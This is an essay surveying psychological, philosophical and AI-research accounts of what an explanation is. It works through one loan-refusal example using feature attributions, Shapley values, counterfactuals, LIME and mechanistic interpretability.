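Bertram Malle, who set out his theory in *How the Mind Explains Behavior* (2004), objects that Kelley's approach treats all behaviour alike. According to Malle, people first judge whether a behaviour was intentional. They explain unintentional behaviour by causes, as when they attribute a sneeze to dust or a typing error to tiredness. They usually explain intentional acts by the agent's reasons, which Malle takes to be beliefs and desires.

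This affects how researchers classify people's explanations. Suppose Elizabeth opens a window. "Because the room was stuffy" seems to locate the cause in the situation, and "because she wanted fresh air" in her. A researcher who sorts answers into "person" and "situation" would count these as opposites. Malle would say that both give part of her reason for opening the window, and that they differ only in whether the speaker mentions her belief that the room was stuffy or her desire for fresh air.

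Malle recognises two other ways of explaining intentional acts. One is to give the background to someone's reasons, for instance that Elizabeth grew up in a draughty house. The other is to state what made the act possible, for instance that she had found the key to the window lock.

An agent's reason can also rest on a mistake. If a man takes an umbrella on the grounds that it will rain, and the day stays dry, rain played no part in what he did. He took the umbrella because he believed it would rain. Anyone who defines an explanation as a reason for an outcome therefore has to say whether "reason" means what the man believed or the fact that he believed it.

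### Explanation as conversation

Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that explaining involves a speaker, a listener and something to be explained. In his account, the speaker first works out what caused an event and then chooses what to tell the listener. In making that choice, the speaker follows the rules of cooperative conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice had described, which are to say what one believes to be true, to say as much as the listener needs and no more, to be relevant and to be clear.

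Suppose a train derails on a bent rail. The train's speed and weight also contributed, because a slower or lighter train might have stayed on the track. But trains run at that speed and weight every day without derailing, so people normally give the bent rail as the explanation. An inspector who already knows about the rail would learn nothing from that explanation. When she asks why the train derailed, she probably wants to know why nobody had repaired the rail.

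Hilton and Ben Slugoski had earlier reinterpreted Kelley's three kinds of information as contrasts of this sort. If most lenders would accept the applicant, this lender stands out, and if this lender accepts most people, the applicant stands out. On this view, people use the information to find the abnormal condition in the case and cite it as the cause.

This makes Hilton's account similar to van Fraassen's, but Hilton's speaker selects only among causes, and the listener's interests cannot turn an irrelevant fact into a cause. The planets' positions on the day of Kennedy's death would be ruled out at the first step, even if the listener believed in astrology.

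### What explaining is for

Producing an explanation can be useful to the person who does it, even if nobody else hears it. In *Explanation*, a review of psychological and philosophical work, Lombrozo notes that people learn from seeking and generating explanations as well as from receiving them. Explanation therefore matters as both a product and a process, and the process can be valuable even when the product is poor.

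An experiment by Lombrozo and Joseph Williams shows the difference. Participants had to learn to sort robots into two kinds from eight examples. An obvious rule worked for six of them, and a subtler rule worked for all eight. Participants asked to explain why particular robots belonged to each kind were more likely to find the subtler rule than those who described the robots, thought aloud or studied freely. The explainers received no feedback on their explanations, so the benefit must have come from the attempt to explain. Explaining leads people to look for broad patterns, which can also make them worse at learning details that fit no pattern.

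Results like these support what Lombrozo calls a functional approach, which defines explanations by what they accomplish. In her account, explaining helps people discover and confirm everyday theories of how things work, which in turn help them predict events and intervene in them. We can therefore judge an explanation by how well it helps someone do these things. If the bank tells the applicant about her missed payments, she can predict that missing another will hurt her chances and that catching up will help. If it instead cites her short time at her address, she may stay there for three years and still be refused.

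Lombrozo acknowledges that it is hard to tell the proper function of explanation from its side effects. Explanations also persuade people and help them store information, and the most persuasive explanation may not be the one that best supports prediction. People's preference for simple explanations illustrates this. A patient's tiredness and weight loss might come from independent cases of insomnia and poor appetite, or from depression that caused both. The second explanation mentions three causes instead of two, but leaves only one of them unexplained. Lombrozo and Michael Pacer found that people tend to prefer this kind of explanation, although they also consider how common each cause is. People who chose the simpler explanation when the frequencies alone did not justify it tended to misremember the frequencies in its favour.

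### How deep everyday explanations go

Frank Keil studies how little people need in order to feel that they can explain something. He and the philosopher Robert Wilson proposed that an explanation is an apparently successful attempt to increase someone's understanding. Because the attempt only has to appear successful, even the bank's misleading letter meets their definition. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes most people's explanatory understanding as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that most people overestimate it.

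The main evidence for the overestimate comes from experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
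4. They answered a question about each mechanism that required real understanding, and read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding of the items again.

People rated their understanding lower once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overestimate the "illusion of explanatory depth". The drop was larger for mechanisms than for other kinds of knowledge. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, note that it was much smaller for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for film plots, and absent for procedures such as cooking pasta. They question Rozenblit and Keil's conclusions, however. Ordinary overconfidence alone would not explain this difference.

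One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not to hear about radio waves. Another possible reason is that people count other people's knowledge as their own. In the four experiments in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, people rated their understanding of unfamiliar natural phenomena higher if they had heard that scientists understood the phenomena, even without being given an explanation. The effect disappeared if the scientists were keeping their explanations secret.

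The meaning of the drop in ratings is less clear. The usual interpretation is that people who try to explain a zipper discover gaps in their knowledge of zippers. But *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found in three preregistered experiments that explaining how a zipper works also lowers people's ratings of how well they know how snow forms. Failing to explain one thing may therefore lower people's confidence in their knowledge generally. On either interpretation, people's feeling that they can explain something is a poor guide to whether they can.

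Keil thinks everyday explanation can still be useful. Scientists have gaps in their understanding too, and in his view science succeeds partly because they learn to rely on what others understand. A driver who knows only that worn tyres can burst has a very shallow explanation of the overturned car, but it is enough for her to replace her own tyres and ask a mechanic about the rest.

### Reasons at the photocopier

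If people's own explanations are often shallow, they may also accept shallow ones from others. In the best-known experiment on this point, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied 120 adults who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York. Just before each person paid, an experimenter with 5 or 20 pages to copy asked to go first. The researchers classed the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person and big if the experimenter had more.

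Some experimenters simply asked to use the machine. Others added "because I have to make copies", which gives no new information, or "because I'm in a rush". These are the shares of people who agreed, with the size of each group:

| Reason given | Small favour | Big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

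The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for big ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a small favour when given any reason, and that they pay attention to the content of the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

Popular accounts have turned this into a claim that any "because" is enough to persuade people. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, for example, wrote that people accepted almost any statement that had the form of an explanation. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) that the data do not support this. Across the small and big favours combined, 37.5 per cent of people agreed when given no reason, 50 per cent when given the empty reason and 62.5 per cent when given the real one.

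The groups were also very small, so the difference between 60 and 93 per cent is only 9 versus 14 people out of 15. Gelman calculates that this gap of 33 percentage points is just over twice its standard error of 14 points. The evidence that the empty reason helps more with small favours than with big ones is weaker still, because that comparison also gives a difference of 33 points but has a standard error of 19.

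Later attempts did not find the effect. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three further studies at copying machines, with 82, 42 and 96 people. In the first, people were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick", which suggests they were listening to the reason. The second and third, which were only partial replications, included requests from the original experiment and did not reproduce its results. Langer and colleagues answered that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is reasonable but much weaker than the claim that made the experiment famous.

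Another problem with using the experiment as evidence about explanation is that it measured whether people gave way, not whether they thought they had heard an explanation. "Because I have to make copies" is also a good agent's reason for wanting to use a photocopier, but it doesn't justify going first, since the other person has to make copies too. Someone might let a person with five pages go first out of politeness, without mistaking the remark for a good reason to do so.

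### Mechanisms and correlations

Experiments that ask people to rate explanations directly give better evidence about what they accept. In nineteenth-century Vienna, about 10 per cent of women who gave birth in one hospital clinic died of puerperal fever, compared with under 4 per cent in another. Women begged to go to the second clinic, so they evidently believed that the first was somehow causing deaths. But nobody could explain the difference until Ignaz Semmelweis found that doctors were going from autopsies to deliveries with matter from corpses on their hands.

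*Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* (2022) takes this case as its starting point and tests whether people judge "A caused B" differently from "B happened because of A". In five experiments with about 1,700 participants in total, the researchers described pairs of seemingly unrelated facts, such as raising twins and noticing an approaching tsunami early. Participants saw a table showing how often the two went together among 160 coastal residents. Some also read a possible mechanism, in which parents of twins get so used to spotting small differences that they notice subtle changes in their surroundings. All participants then rated either the strength of the causal relationship or the quality of the explanation on a nine-point scale. In some versions they rated how well they understood the relationship instead.

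Evidence of a correlation and a description of the mechanism each raised ratings of both causal claims and explanations, but the correlation had a larger effect on causal ratings and the mechanism had a larger effect on explanation ratings. In an experiment with 251 people, a strong correlation raised causal ratings from 2.59 to 7.46 and explanation ratings from 2.76 to 5.74. Describing the mechanism in full added about 1.04 points to the explanation ratings and 0.44 to the causal ratings. Two later experiments, with 91 and 405 people, also found that the mechanism raised explanation ratings more than causal ratings. The first experiment, with 492 people, had not found a significant difference of this kind, perhaps because a long initial practice session on reading tables drew attention to the correlations.

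The final experiment also tested how people could use each kind of information. Participants guessed which of two people was more likely to notice a tsunami early. When one of the two was raising twins, either a strong correlation or a mechanism made participants more willing to pick her. When one was instead an expert at spotting forged paintings, only the mechanism made a difference, because it suggested that anyone who attends to fine detail might notice the signs. This fits Lombrozo's view that explanations help people deal with new situations. It also suggests that, at least in ordinary judgment, to call something an explanation is to claim more than that one thing caused another.

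However, the experimenters had made up the mechanism, and participants read it only as something researchers had thought of when designing a survey. A plausible story was enough to improve the explanation. The bank could exploit this by adding to its letter that people who have recently moved tend to face unexpected costs and so fall behind on their loans. The applicant might well find the letter more convincing, although the lender's rule would still give her address no weight.

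### The effect of a name

In a play by Molière, a medical student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", and his examiners applaud. The joke is that the phrase seems to mean only that opium puts people to sleep. In three experiments with 160 people each, *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) tested whether names like this improve explanations.

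In one story, a man called Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a colleague jokingly tells him to. Half the participants read that Randy has a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. The other half read the same description plus a name the researchers had invented for the tendency, "Depathapy". On a seven-point scale, people rated the explanation 4.40 on average with the name and 3.40 without it. People who read the name also blamed Randy less and thought it more likely that everyone with the tendency shared a common cause.

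In their second and third experiments, Giffin and colleagues tested why the name helped. When both versions said that Randy had a "condition" defined by the tendency, the version with the name was still rated higher, at 4.39 against 3.58. When both said that the condition *causes* the tendency, the name no longer made a significant difference. Giffin and colleagues infer that a name leads people to assume an underlying cause, so it adds little once the explanation mentions one. Their participants were all American online workers and the stories all described unusual behaviour, so names may matter less in other areas.

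Technical language can have a similar effect. Giffin and colleagues describe earlier work by Deena Weisberg, Keil and others on circular explanations of psychological findings. Adding an irrelevant remark about circuitry in the brain's frontal lobes made the explanations more satisfying to laypeople, though not to experts.

Doctors know the causes of many conditions they name, so it is often sensible to assume that a named condition has a known cause. But nobody in these experiments learned what caused Depathapy, and the name would not have helped them predict or change Randy's behaviour any better than the description of his tendency did. Both versions give only one reason why Randy took the painting, his tendency to obey commands, so they are equally good if an explanation has to give a reason. The version with the invented name would be better if an explanation were simply whatever people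 find satisfying.

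## How have AI researchers defined explanation?

AI researchers mostly define an explanation as what a method returns, which may be a list of rules, a set of numbers, an altered input or a simplified copy of a model. Many papers propose a method without defining explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method and 11 per cent formally defined what explanations should achieve. The language model's answers matched a hand check in 88 per cent of 25 cases.

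### Rule traces and abduction

In the 1970s, researchers built expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of them, MYCIN, helped doctors diagnose infections and choose antibiotics. When a doctor asked why it had reached a conclusion, it displayed the rules it had applied, translated into English. An explanation in this sense is a trace, a record of the program's steps.

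One of MYCIN's rules was that if a patient has an infection and lives in the San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. A trace could show this rule but not why living there matters, because the program contained nothing about how people catch the fungus. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), MYCIN's developers did not see this as a fault at first, since producing any readable trace was a substantial advance. It became a problem when people tried to extend the rules or teach with them. In 1988 Johanna Moore and William Swartout used the term "recap as explanation" myth for the idea that replaying a program's steps is enough to explain its conclusion.

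A trace of the refused loan would show the clerk the arithmetic behind the score of 2, but not why a missed payment takes off three points. Researchers designed later expert systems to supply this kind of background and to track what each user already knew. Little new research appeared from the early 1990s to the early 2010s, a period Mueller and colleagues call an "Explainability Winter". Interest returned with neural networks. A full trace of a large network would list billions of multiplications, so newer methods produce something shorter.

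Other early work defined explanation through abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would account for it. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, give the definition in logical notation:

KB ∪ A ⊨ o

Here KB is the program's background knowledge, o is the observation, A is a set of hypotheses from a permitted list, and ⊨ means "entails". Usually A must also be consistent with KB and contain no unnecessary hypotheses. Suppose KB includes the rule that a burst tyre at high speed overturns a car, and the fact that this car was going fast. If the observation is that the car overturned, the program can return "a tyre burst" as an explanation.

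This is close to Hempel's model, with two changes. First, the ban on superfluous hypotheses excludes irrelevant ones, such as the magician's hex on the salt. Second, the hypothesis need not be true. If investigators later find four intact tyres, the burst-tyre hypothesis contradicts the program's information and stops being an explanation, which is the result Hempel and Oppenheim wanted to avoid. The flagpole problem remains, because the length of the shadow still entails the height of the pole. The shadow therefore counts as an explanation of the height unless the list of permitted hypotheses excludes it.

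### What the recipient already knows

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl account for the direction of explanation by replacing logical entailment with causal equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others, and we can intervene by setting a variable to a new value and leaving the other equations unchanged. As in Woodward's account, the flagpole's height then explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse.

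Their definition of explanation uses a definition of cause. Roughly, a fact is a cause of an outcome if changing it would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at values they did not actually have. An explanation also depends on the recipient, whose knowledge they represent as a set K of situations that the recipient considers possible. A fact X = x explains an outcome to that person if:

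1. The outcome occurs in every situation in K, so the recipient knows about it.
2. In every situation in K where X = x is true, it is a cause of the outcome, perhaps with superfluous parts.
3. No smaller part of X = x would meet the second condition.
4. X = x is true in some situations in K and false in others, so the recipient does not yet know it.

Suppose two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest. If the forest burns only when both matches fall, each arsonist is a cause of the fire, but naming one does not normally explain it, because we would still ask who the accomplice was. If either match would have been enough, each arsonist is still a cause, and naming either one explains the fire.

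The fourth condition makes explanations differ from person to person. In an example that Halpern and Pearl take from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. Someone who knows about his job but not the danger of asbestos needs to hear how asbestos fibres cause cancer, while someone who already knows the danger needs to hear about his job. Similarly, a clerk who has the applicant's file needs to be told the lender's rule, and a manager who knows the rule needs to be told what is in the file.

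If an applicant knows both, nothing else can count as an explanation for her, which is odd, because we would normally say that she already has one. The definition works better as an account of what to tell someone than of why an outcome came about. However, her years at the address could never be an explanation, no matter what she didn't know, because they fail the second condition.

### Four explanations of one refusal

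Current methods for explaining machine-learning models return several kinds of output, and the loan rule is simple enough that four of them can be worked out by hand. In what follows, f is the model and x is the applicant's file, which records an income of 40,000 and two missed payments.

A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for its contribution. The contributions c₁ to cₙ add up to the difference between the output for x and the output for a baseline b, a comparison case that the researcher picks:

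f(x) = f(b) + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Because the loan rule just adds up weighted inputs, each contribution is the weight times the difference between the applicant and the baseline. If the baseline is someone who earns 60,000 and has missed no payments, the contributions to the score are:

income: 2 × (4 − 6) = −4

missed payments: −3 × (2 − 0) = −6

Her years at the address contribute 0, whatever the difference. The baseline scores 12, and 12 − 4 − 6 = 2. Other baselines give different contributions:

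| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000, none missed | 12 | −4 | −6 |
| 60,000, two missed | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| 40,000, one missed | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| No income, none missed | 0 | +8 | −6 |

In the last row, her income counts strongly in her favour. All the figures are correct, but they compare her with different people. The baseline serves as the contrast in a why-question, and someone who sees only the contributions cannot tell which contrast was used. This matters in practice because two well-known attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, sometimes use zero as the baseline (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, 2025).

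These figures explain the score. To explain the decision, which can only be yes or no, we can use Shapley values, a formula from game theory on which the popular method SHAP is based. We start from the baseline, switch the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, record what each switch changes, and average over every possible order. Take the baseline in the first row, and count approval as 1 and refusal as 0:

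- If income switches first, the score falls from 12 to 8 and the lender still approves, so income gets 0. Switching the missed payments then brings a refusal, so they get −1.
- If missed payments switch first, the score falls from 12 to 6 and the lender still approves, so they get 0. Income then gets −1.

The average is −½ for each. Missed payments therefore contributed more than income to the low score, but the two contributed equally to the refusal. Large models have too many inputs to try every order, so programs sample some of them. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* warns that two runs on the same model and data can then pick out different features as important.

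A *counterfactual explanation* is an altered input x′ that would have produced a different output, usually the nearest one:

f(x′) ≠ f(x), with the distance between x and x′ as small as possible

With one fewer missed payment, the applicant would have scored 8 − 3 = 5. With an income of 55,000, she would have scored 11 − 6 = 5. Either change would have led to approval. Which change is nearer depends on how we compare income with missed payments. If 10,000 of income counts as much as one missed payment, the income change has a distance of 1.5 and the missed-payment change has a distance of 1, so the missed-payment change is nearer. If 20,000 of income counts as much as one missed payment, the income change is nearer, at 0.75.

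The nearest change may also be useless to the applicant, who can't undo a missed payment but might find a better-paid job. A lender could take advantage of having several true counterfactuals to choose from. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* gives the example of telling a rejected woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned more, been in her job ten years longer and asked for less money, while hiding that the model would also have approved her if she were a man.

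A *minimal sufficient reason* is a set of features that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. A set S is sufficient if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that has the same values as x for the features in S

and it is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Logicians call such sets prime implicants, and Čyras and colleagues describe how researchers compute them for models that they can write out as logical formulas. An income of 40,000 does not guarantee refusal, because with no missed payments the score would be 8. Two missed payments do not guarantee it either, because with an income of 60,000 the score would be 6. Together they do, so the minimal sufficient reason is her income and her missed payments. This depends on which applicants we consider possible. If the lender dealt only with people earning less than 55,000, two missed payments would be sufficient by themselves.

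A *local surrogate* is a simple model g that imitates f near the case in question. LIME, the best-known method of this kind, picks the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how far g's outputs are from f's, π gives more weight to inputs close to x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. If g is a weighted sum and imitates the score, it simply recovers the lender's weights. To imitate the decision, suppose we give equal weight to four applicants, with incomes of 40,000 or 60,000 and one or two missed payments. The lender refuses only the one with the lower income and two missed payments. The weighted sum with the smallest squared error is then

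approval ≈ 0.25 + 0.25 × income − 0.5 × missed payments

with income in tens of thousands as before. This gives our applicant 0.25 and the other three 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25, so if we treat anything above 0.5 as approval, it gets all four right. But if we look only at people who earn between 30,000 and 50,000 and have missed two or three payments, the lender refuses them all. The best surrogate is then a constant 0, and no feature seems to matter.

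The four kinds of explanation differ even though we know the lender's rule completely, so methods can't disagree only because large models are opaque. The explanations differ partly because they answer different questions. According to *GFGE* (2026), someone who asks for an explanation may want a reason, a contrast, a hypothetical outcome, a feasible change or a general pattern. Čyras and colleagues add changes to the system itself, such as lowering the passing score to 2. None of the four kinds gives any role to the applicant's years at her address, so none supports the bank's misleading letter.

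### Miller's findings about people

Miller argued in 2017 that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He compared this to inmates running an asylum, because the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps everyone else. His review surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and drew out four findings about everyday explanation:

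- People ask why one thing happened rather than another.
- They select one or two causes, in a biased way, and do not expect a complete list.
- A statistical generalisation satisfies them less than a cause does.
- They explain things in conversation, and adapt what they say to what they think the listener believes.

Miller illustrates several of these with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. When a person asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", the program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. In Miller's table of features, spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, so the answer selects one difference out of three. When the person points out that an octopus can have eight legs too, the number of legs no longer explains the label, and the program answers that it only classifies arthropods.

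Counterfactuals fit these findings best of the four kinds of output for the loan, because they start from a different outcome and usually mention few features. An attribution over hundreds of inputs doesn't select among them, and its contrast is only implicit in the baseline.

Miller's evidence comes mostly from people explaining things to other people. He cites an argument by Maartje de Graaf and Malle that people will expect the same kinds of explanation from machines because they attribute human-like traits to them. This is plausible but needs testing with each kind of system. The four findings also concern which explanations suit people, not which are correct, so a letter that wrongly attributes a decision to the applicant's address could fit all of them. Miller takes explainable AI to mean revealing the underlying causes of a decision, which excludes such a letter, but his account then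 also needs a definition of cause.

### Interventionism applied to AI

Woodward's interventionism could supply that definition, and some philosophers have proposed adopting it for AI. Applied to a model b, an explanation of its output for an input x₁ consists of a statement of that input and a generalisation G such that

G(x₁) ≈ b(x₁)

G(x₂) ≈ b(x₂) for at least one other input x₂, where b(x₂) ≠ b(x₁)

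where ≈ means "equal within a chosen margin of error". In other words, the generalisation must give the right output for the actual case and for at least one case that would have turned out differently.

The main difference from counterfactual explanations is the generalisation. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. The window would have survived if the Earth had been much more massive, because the ball would have dropped before reaching it. But this explains little to anyone who does not know the law connecting mass and gravity. "It would have survived if the ball had been slower" is a better explanation, mainly because we can guess the general rule that glass breaks when something hits it fast enough.

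Such guesses are less reliable with AI systems. One image classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but got the same photograph right when the shovel was red or blue. The counterfactual about the shovel's colour is true, but we can't tell from it which other yellow objects would cause the same mistake. A generalisation also has to cover cases with different outputs. A list of all the pictures that a classifier labels "robin" describes what it does without showing what makes it assign that label.

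An experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) on a system that advised on insulin doses gives this proposal some support. People who saw two example cases for each decision were no better at identifying the important factor than people who saw no explanation. People who saw a rule were better at identifying it, but no better at predicting the system's advice. Each rule covered only a single decision, which may be why the rules did not help with prediction.

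The minimum requirement is very weak. The surrogate we fitted to four applicants meets it, since it gives the right decision for the refused applicant and for three who would get loans. But it would approve someone with an income of 20,000 and no missed payments, whom the lender would score at 4 and refuse. Supporters of the interventionist definition say that such a generalisation explains, but less deeply than one that is more accurate or covers more cases. This is a problem for large neural networks, because a generalisation accurate for every input might be as complicated as the network itself.

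### Explanations of a model's internal workings

A generalisation about inputs and outputs can also be accurate without describing what happens in between. Suppose another lender's computer makes exactly the same decisions as the first lender's, but does so by looking up each applicant in a table that stores a decision for every possible file. The scoring formula predicts this computer's decisions perfectly, even though the computer never calculates a score.

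This difference is central to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to work out the computations inside neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as the study of explanations with four properties:

- *Model-level* explanations are about the neural network and not the software around it. A language model, for instance, only assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text. Other software picks one of them, and may also run searches or combine several models.
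- *Ontic* explanations refer to things that really exist in the network. A useful fiction may help people predict what the network will do, but it does not qualify.
- *Causal-mechanistic* explanations trace the steps from input to output without gaps. A correlation, a general law or a statement of what some component is for would not be enough.
- *Falsifiable* explanations make predictions that a test could show to be wrong, for example that disabling a certain component will change the output in a certain way.

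They also define two ways an explanation can fit a network. An explanation is "behaviourally faithful" if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its values for each intermediate stage match those the network computes at each layer. The scoring formula is behaviourally faithful to both lenders' computers but explanatorily faithful only to the one that calculates scores.

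Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers then try to extract. This puts them closer to Craver, who calls the facts themselves explanations, than to Wright. But they also hold that the best account to extract depends on who wants it, since an engineer who needs a safety guarantee requires more precision than one making a rough adjustment. These two claims are compatible if the network determines which accounts are correct and people's purposes determine which correct account is most useful.

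It is hard to verify that an explanation meets the definition. *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), discusses two research teams that studied the same task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. Both explanations had seemed valid. They cannot both describe what is really in the network, but the definition alone isn't enough to decide which to reject. The paper therefore suggests comparing rival explanations by further qualities, including how simple they are, how well they predict new data, and how hard they are to adjust to fit contrary evidence.

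The definition is also deliberately narrow and covers only the network. It excludes the reasoning a chatbot writes out before answering, which belongs to the wider system. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer because a search returned an outdated page, an account of the network alone will miss the main reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the focus on models as a historical accident and think a separate field could study whole systems.

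### Unstated assumptions

Researchers who never define explanation still make assumptions about it. Mattioli and colleagues examined the original papers behind influential methods and sorted them by whether they treat explanations as existing independently of people, and by how they think we can come to know them. Four methods that all work backwards through a network to highlight important parts of an image ended up in four different groups:

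- The simplest calculates how much a small change to each pixel would alter the output, and treats the result as the explanation.
- Grad-CAM's developers judged their highlighted regions by how well they located the object in the picture.
- The developers of layer-wise relevance propagation stipulated that an explanation is a sum of terms, one for each input, and supported the method mainly by showing that the resulting images looked sensible.
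- Integrated Gradients explains an output only relative to a baseline.

Mattioli and colleagues conclude that a test suited to one group may be meaningless for another. For example, it would be a mistake to reject a method for not matching human expectations if it was never meant to match them.

Some of their classifications seem exaggerated. They call Integrated Gradients "postmodern" on the grounds that it allows only for relations, not for an explanation of a single output. But in the loan case, the −4 for income is an objective fact about the difference between two files, and one can use a baseline without denying that explanations exist. They also class counterfactual explanations as realist, although these compare inputs too. They are right, however, on a more modest point. Grad-CAM's test measures whether the method finds the object, not whether it finds what the model used. If a model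 recognises boats by the water around them, even perfectly accurate highlighting would do badly on this test.

Researchers also disagree about what the field should do next. A separate paper, also titled *Position* (2026), argues that XAI needs explicit causal assumptions to be coherent. Moshkovitz and colleagues want definitions tied to what each explanation is for, such as finding errors in a model or helping someone make a decision. They consider the reply that theory can follow practice, as it did in deep learning, but point out that deep-learning researchers could measure how much their models' predictions improved. XAI has no comparable measure. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners in their survey, 26 said that explanation methods had helped them at least moderately, but 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

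## Must an explanation be understood to count as one?

Suppose a lender uses a large neural network to refuse a loan, and gives the applicant an accurate record of the billion multiplications that led to the refusal. Nobody could follow this record. Philosophers of science have mostly held that an account can be an explanation even if nobody grasps it. Many psychologists and XAI researchers would say that the applicant still has no explanation, because nothing has become intelligible to her. Philosophers call this second view *psychologism* about explanation. Any general definition of explanation has to either mention understanding or leave it out, so it has to take a position on this disagreement.

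### The case for leaving understanding out

Hempel, Salmon and Craver disagree about what an explanation consists of, but all three deny that it depends on anyone's state of mind. In a passage that Craver quotes, Salmon wrote that explanations of nonhuman facts exist "whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them".

Craver mainly argues that we can tell good explanations from bad ones, and explanations from mere descriptions or predictions, only by looking at what in the world is responsible for the outcome. Another argument is that some mechanisms have too many interacting parts for any one person to keep track of. Research by Mary Hegarty suggests that people struggle even with simple mechanisms once these have more than a handful of parts. If people had to be able to grasp an explanation for it to count as one, a disease with a complicated enough mechanism would have no explanation,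 and it might gain one if human memory improved. It seems better to say that the disease has an explanation that is too complicated for us.

Hempel and Oppenheim had a different argument against requiring understanding, which Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2018) summarise in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*. If "understanding" means a feeling of familiarity, it is a bad requirement, because Newton's law of gravitation was unfamiliar when he proposed it and false accounts often feel familiar. If it means knowing a correct explanation, the requirement adds nothing, because we must already have said what a correct explanation is.

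Craver makes a similar point against the philosopher Paul Churchland, who held that we understand something when it activates a prototype, a stored pattern in the brain that represents things of that kind. If we know a man called Ike well, thinking of him brings to mind that he belongs to a gang, weighs 210 pounds and plays the guitar. His gang membership may help explain why he is a bookie, but his weight does not, although both are part of the same pattern. We have to say which facts his choice of work depended on before we can say which thoughts amount to understanding it.

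### The case for building it in

Achinstein treats the act of explaining as the basic concept and defines the other uses of "explanation" in terms of it. In his definition, which Hochstein quotes, a speaker explains something only if they intend their words to make it understandable. Someone who reads the lender's formula aloud to test a microphone is therefore not explaining anything, although a clerk who says the same words to an applicant may be.

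His definition requires the speaker to intend to produce understanding, but not to succeed. A teacher whose students fail to follow a lecture may still have been explaining. Gaszczyk (2023), in *Helping Others to Understand*, proposes instead that an explanation is proper only if it puts the audience in a position to understand. But a speaker can break a rule of this kind and still perform the act, just as a false assertion is still an assertion. So on both accounts, an explanation can take place without the audience understanding it.

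Gaszczyk also allows that someone can gain genuine understanding from partly false statements. His example is a video series in which experts explain one subject to people ranging from a child to a fellow expert, and simplify heavily at the lower levels. This view fits good teaching, but it makes it harder to exclude the bank's misleading letter about the applicant's address. Distinguishing a helpful simplification from a false reason therefore requires something other than the reader's sense of having understood.

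XAI researchers often go further than Achinstein and require that an explanation be understood. According to *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, an account is not an explanation for a person who cannot process it. The paper suggests testing for real understanding by its effects, such as whether an engineer can find and fix a bug after reading the account. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation relative to a representative of a target group, and treats explaining as an exchange that continues until it has met the person's need. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) likewise treats the recipient's understanding as the goal.

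The best argument that an explanation must be understood concerns what explanations are for. In *Scientific Explanation: Putting Communication First*, Potochnik discusses Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the complete state of the universe and all its laws, and can therefore predict everything. Our minds, unlike the demon's, are limited, so we value explanations for making a complicated world manageable. An account that no limited mind could use would lack what makes explanations worth having.

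Hochstein adds the example of boiling water, which physicists can model only by treating the pot as if it were infinitely large, although a finite number of molecules produce the change to gas. If the molecules themselves were the explanation, anyone could supply it by pointing at the pot. The example shows that finding and stating an explanation takes work, but it does not refute Craver, who could reply that pointing at the pot fails to pick out which facts about it matter.

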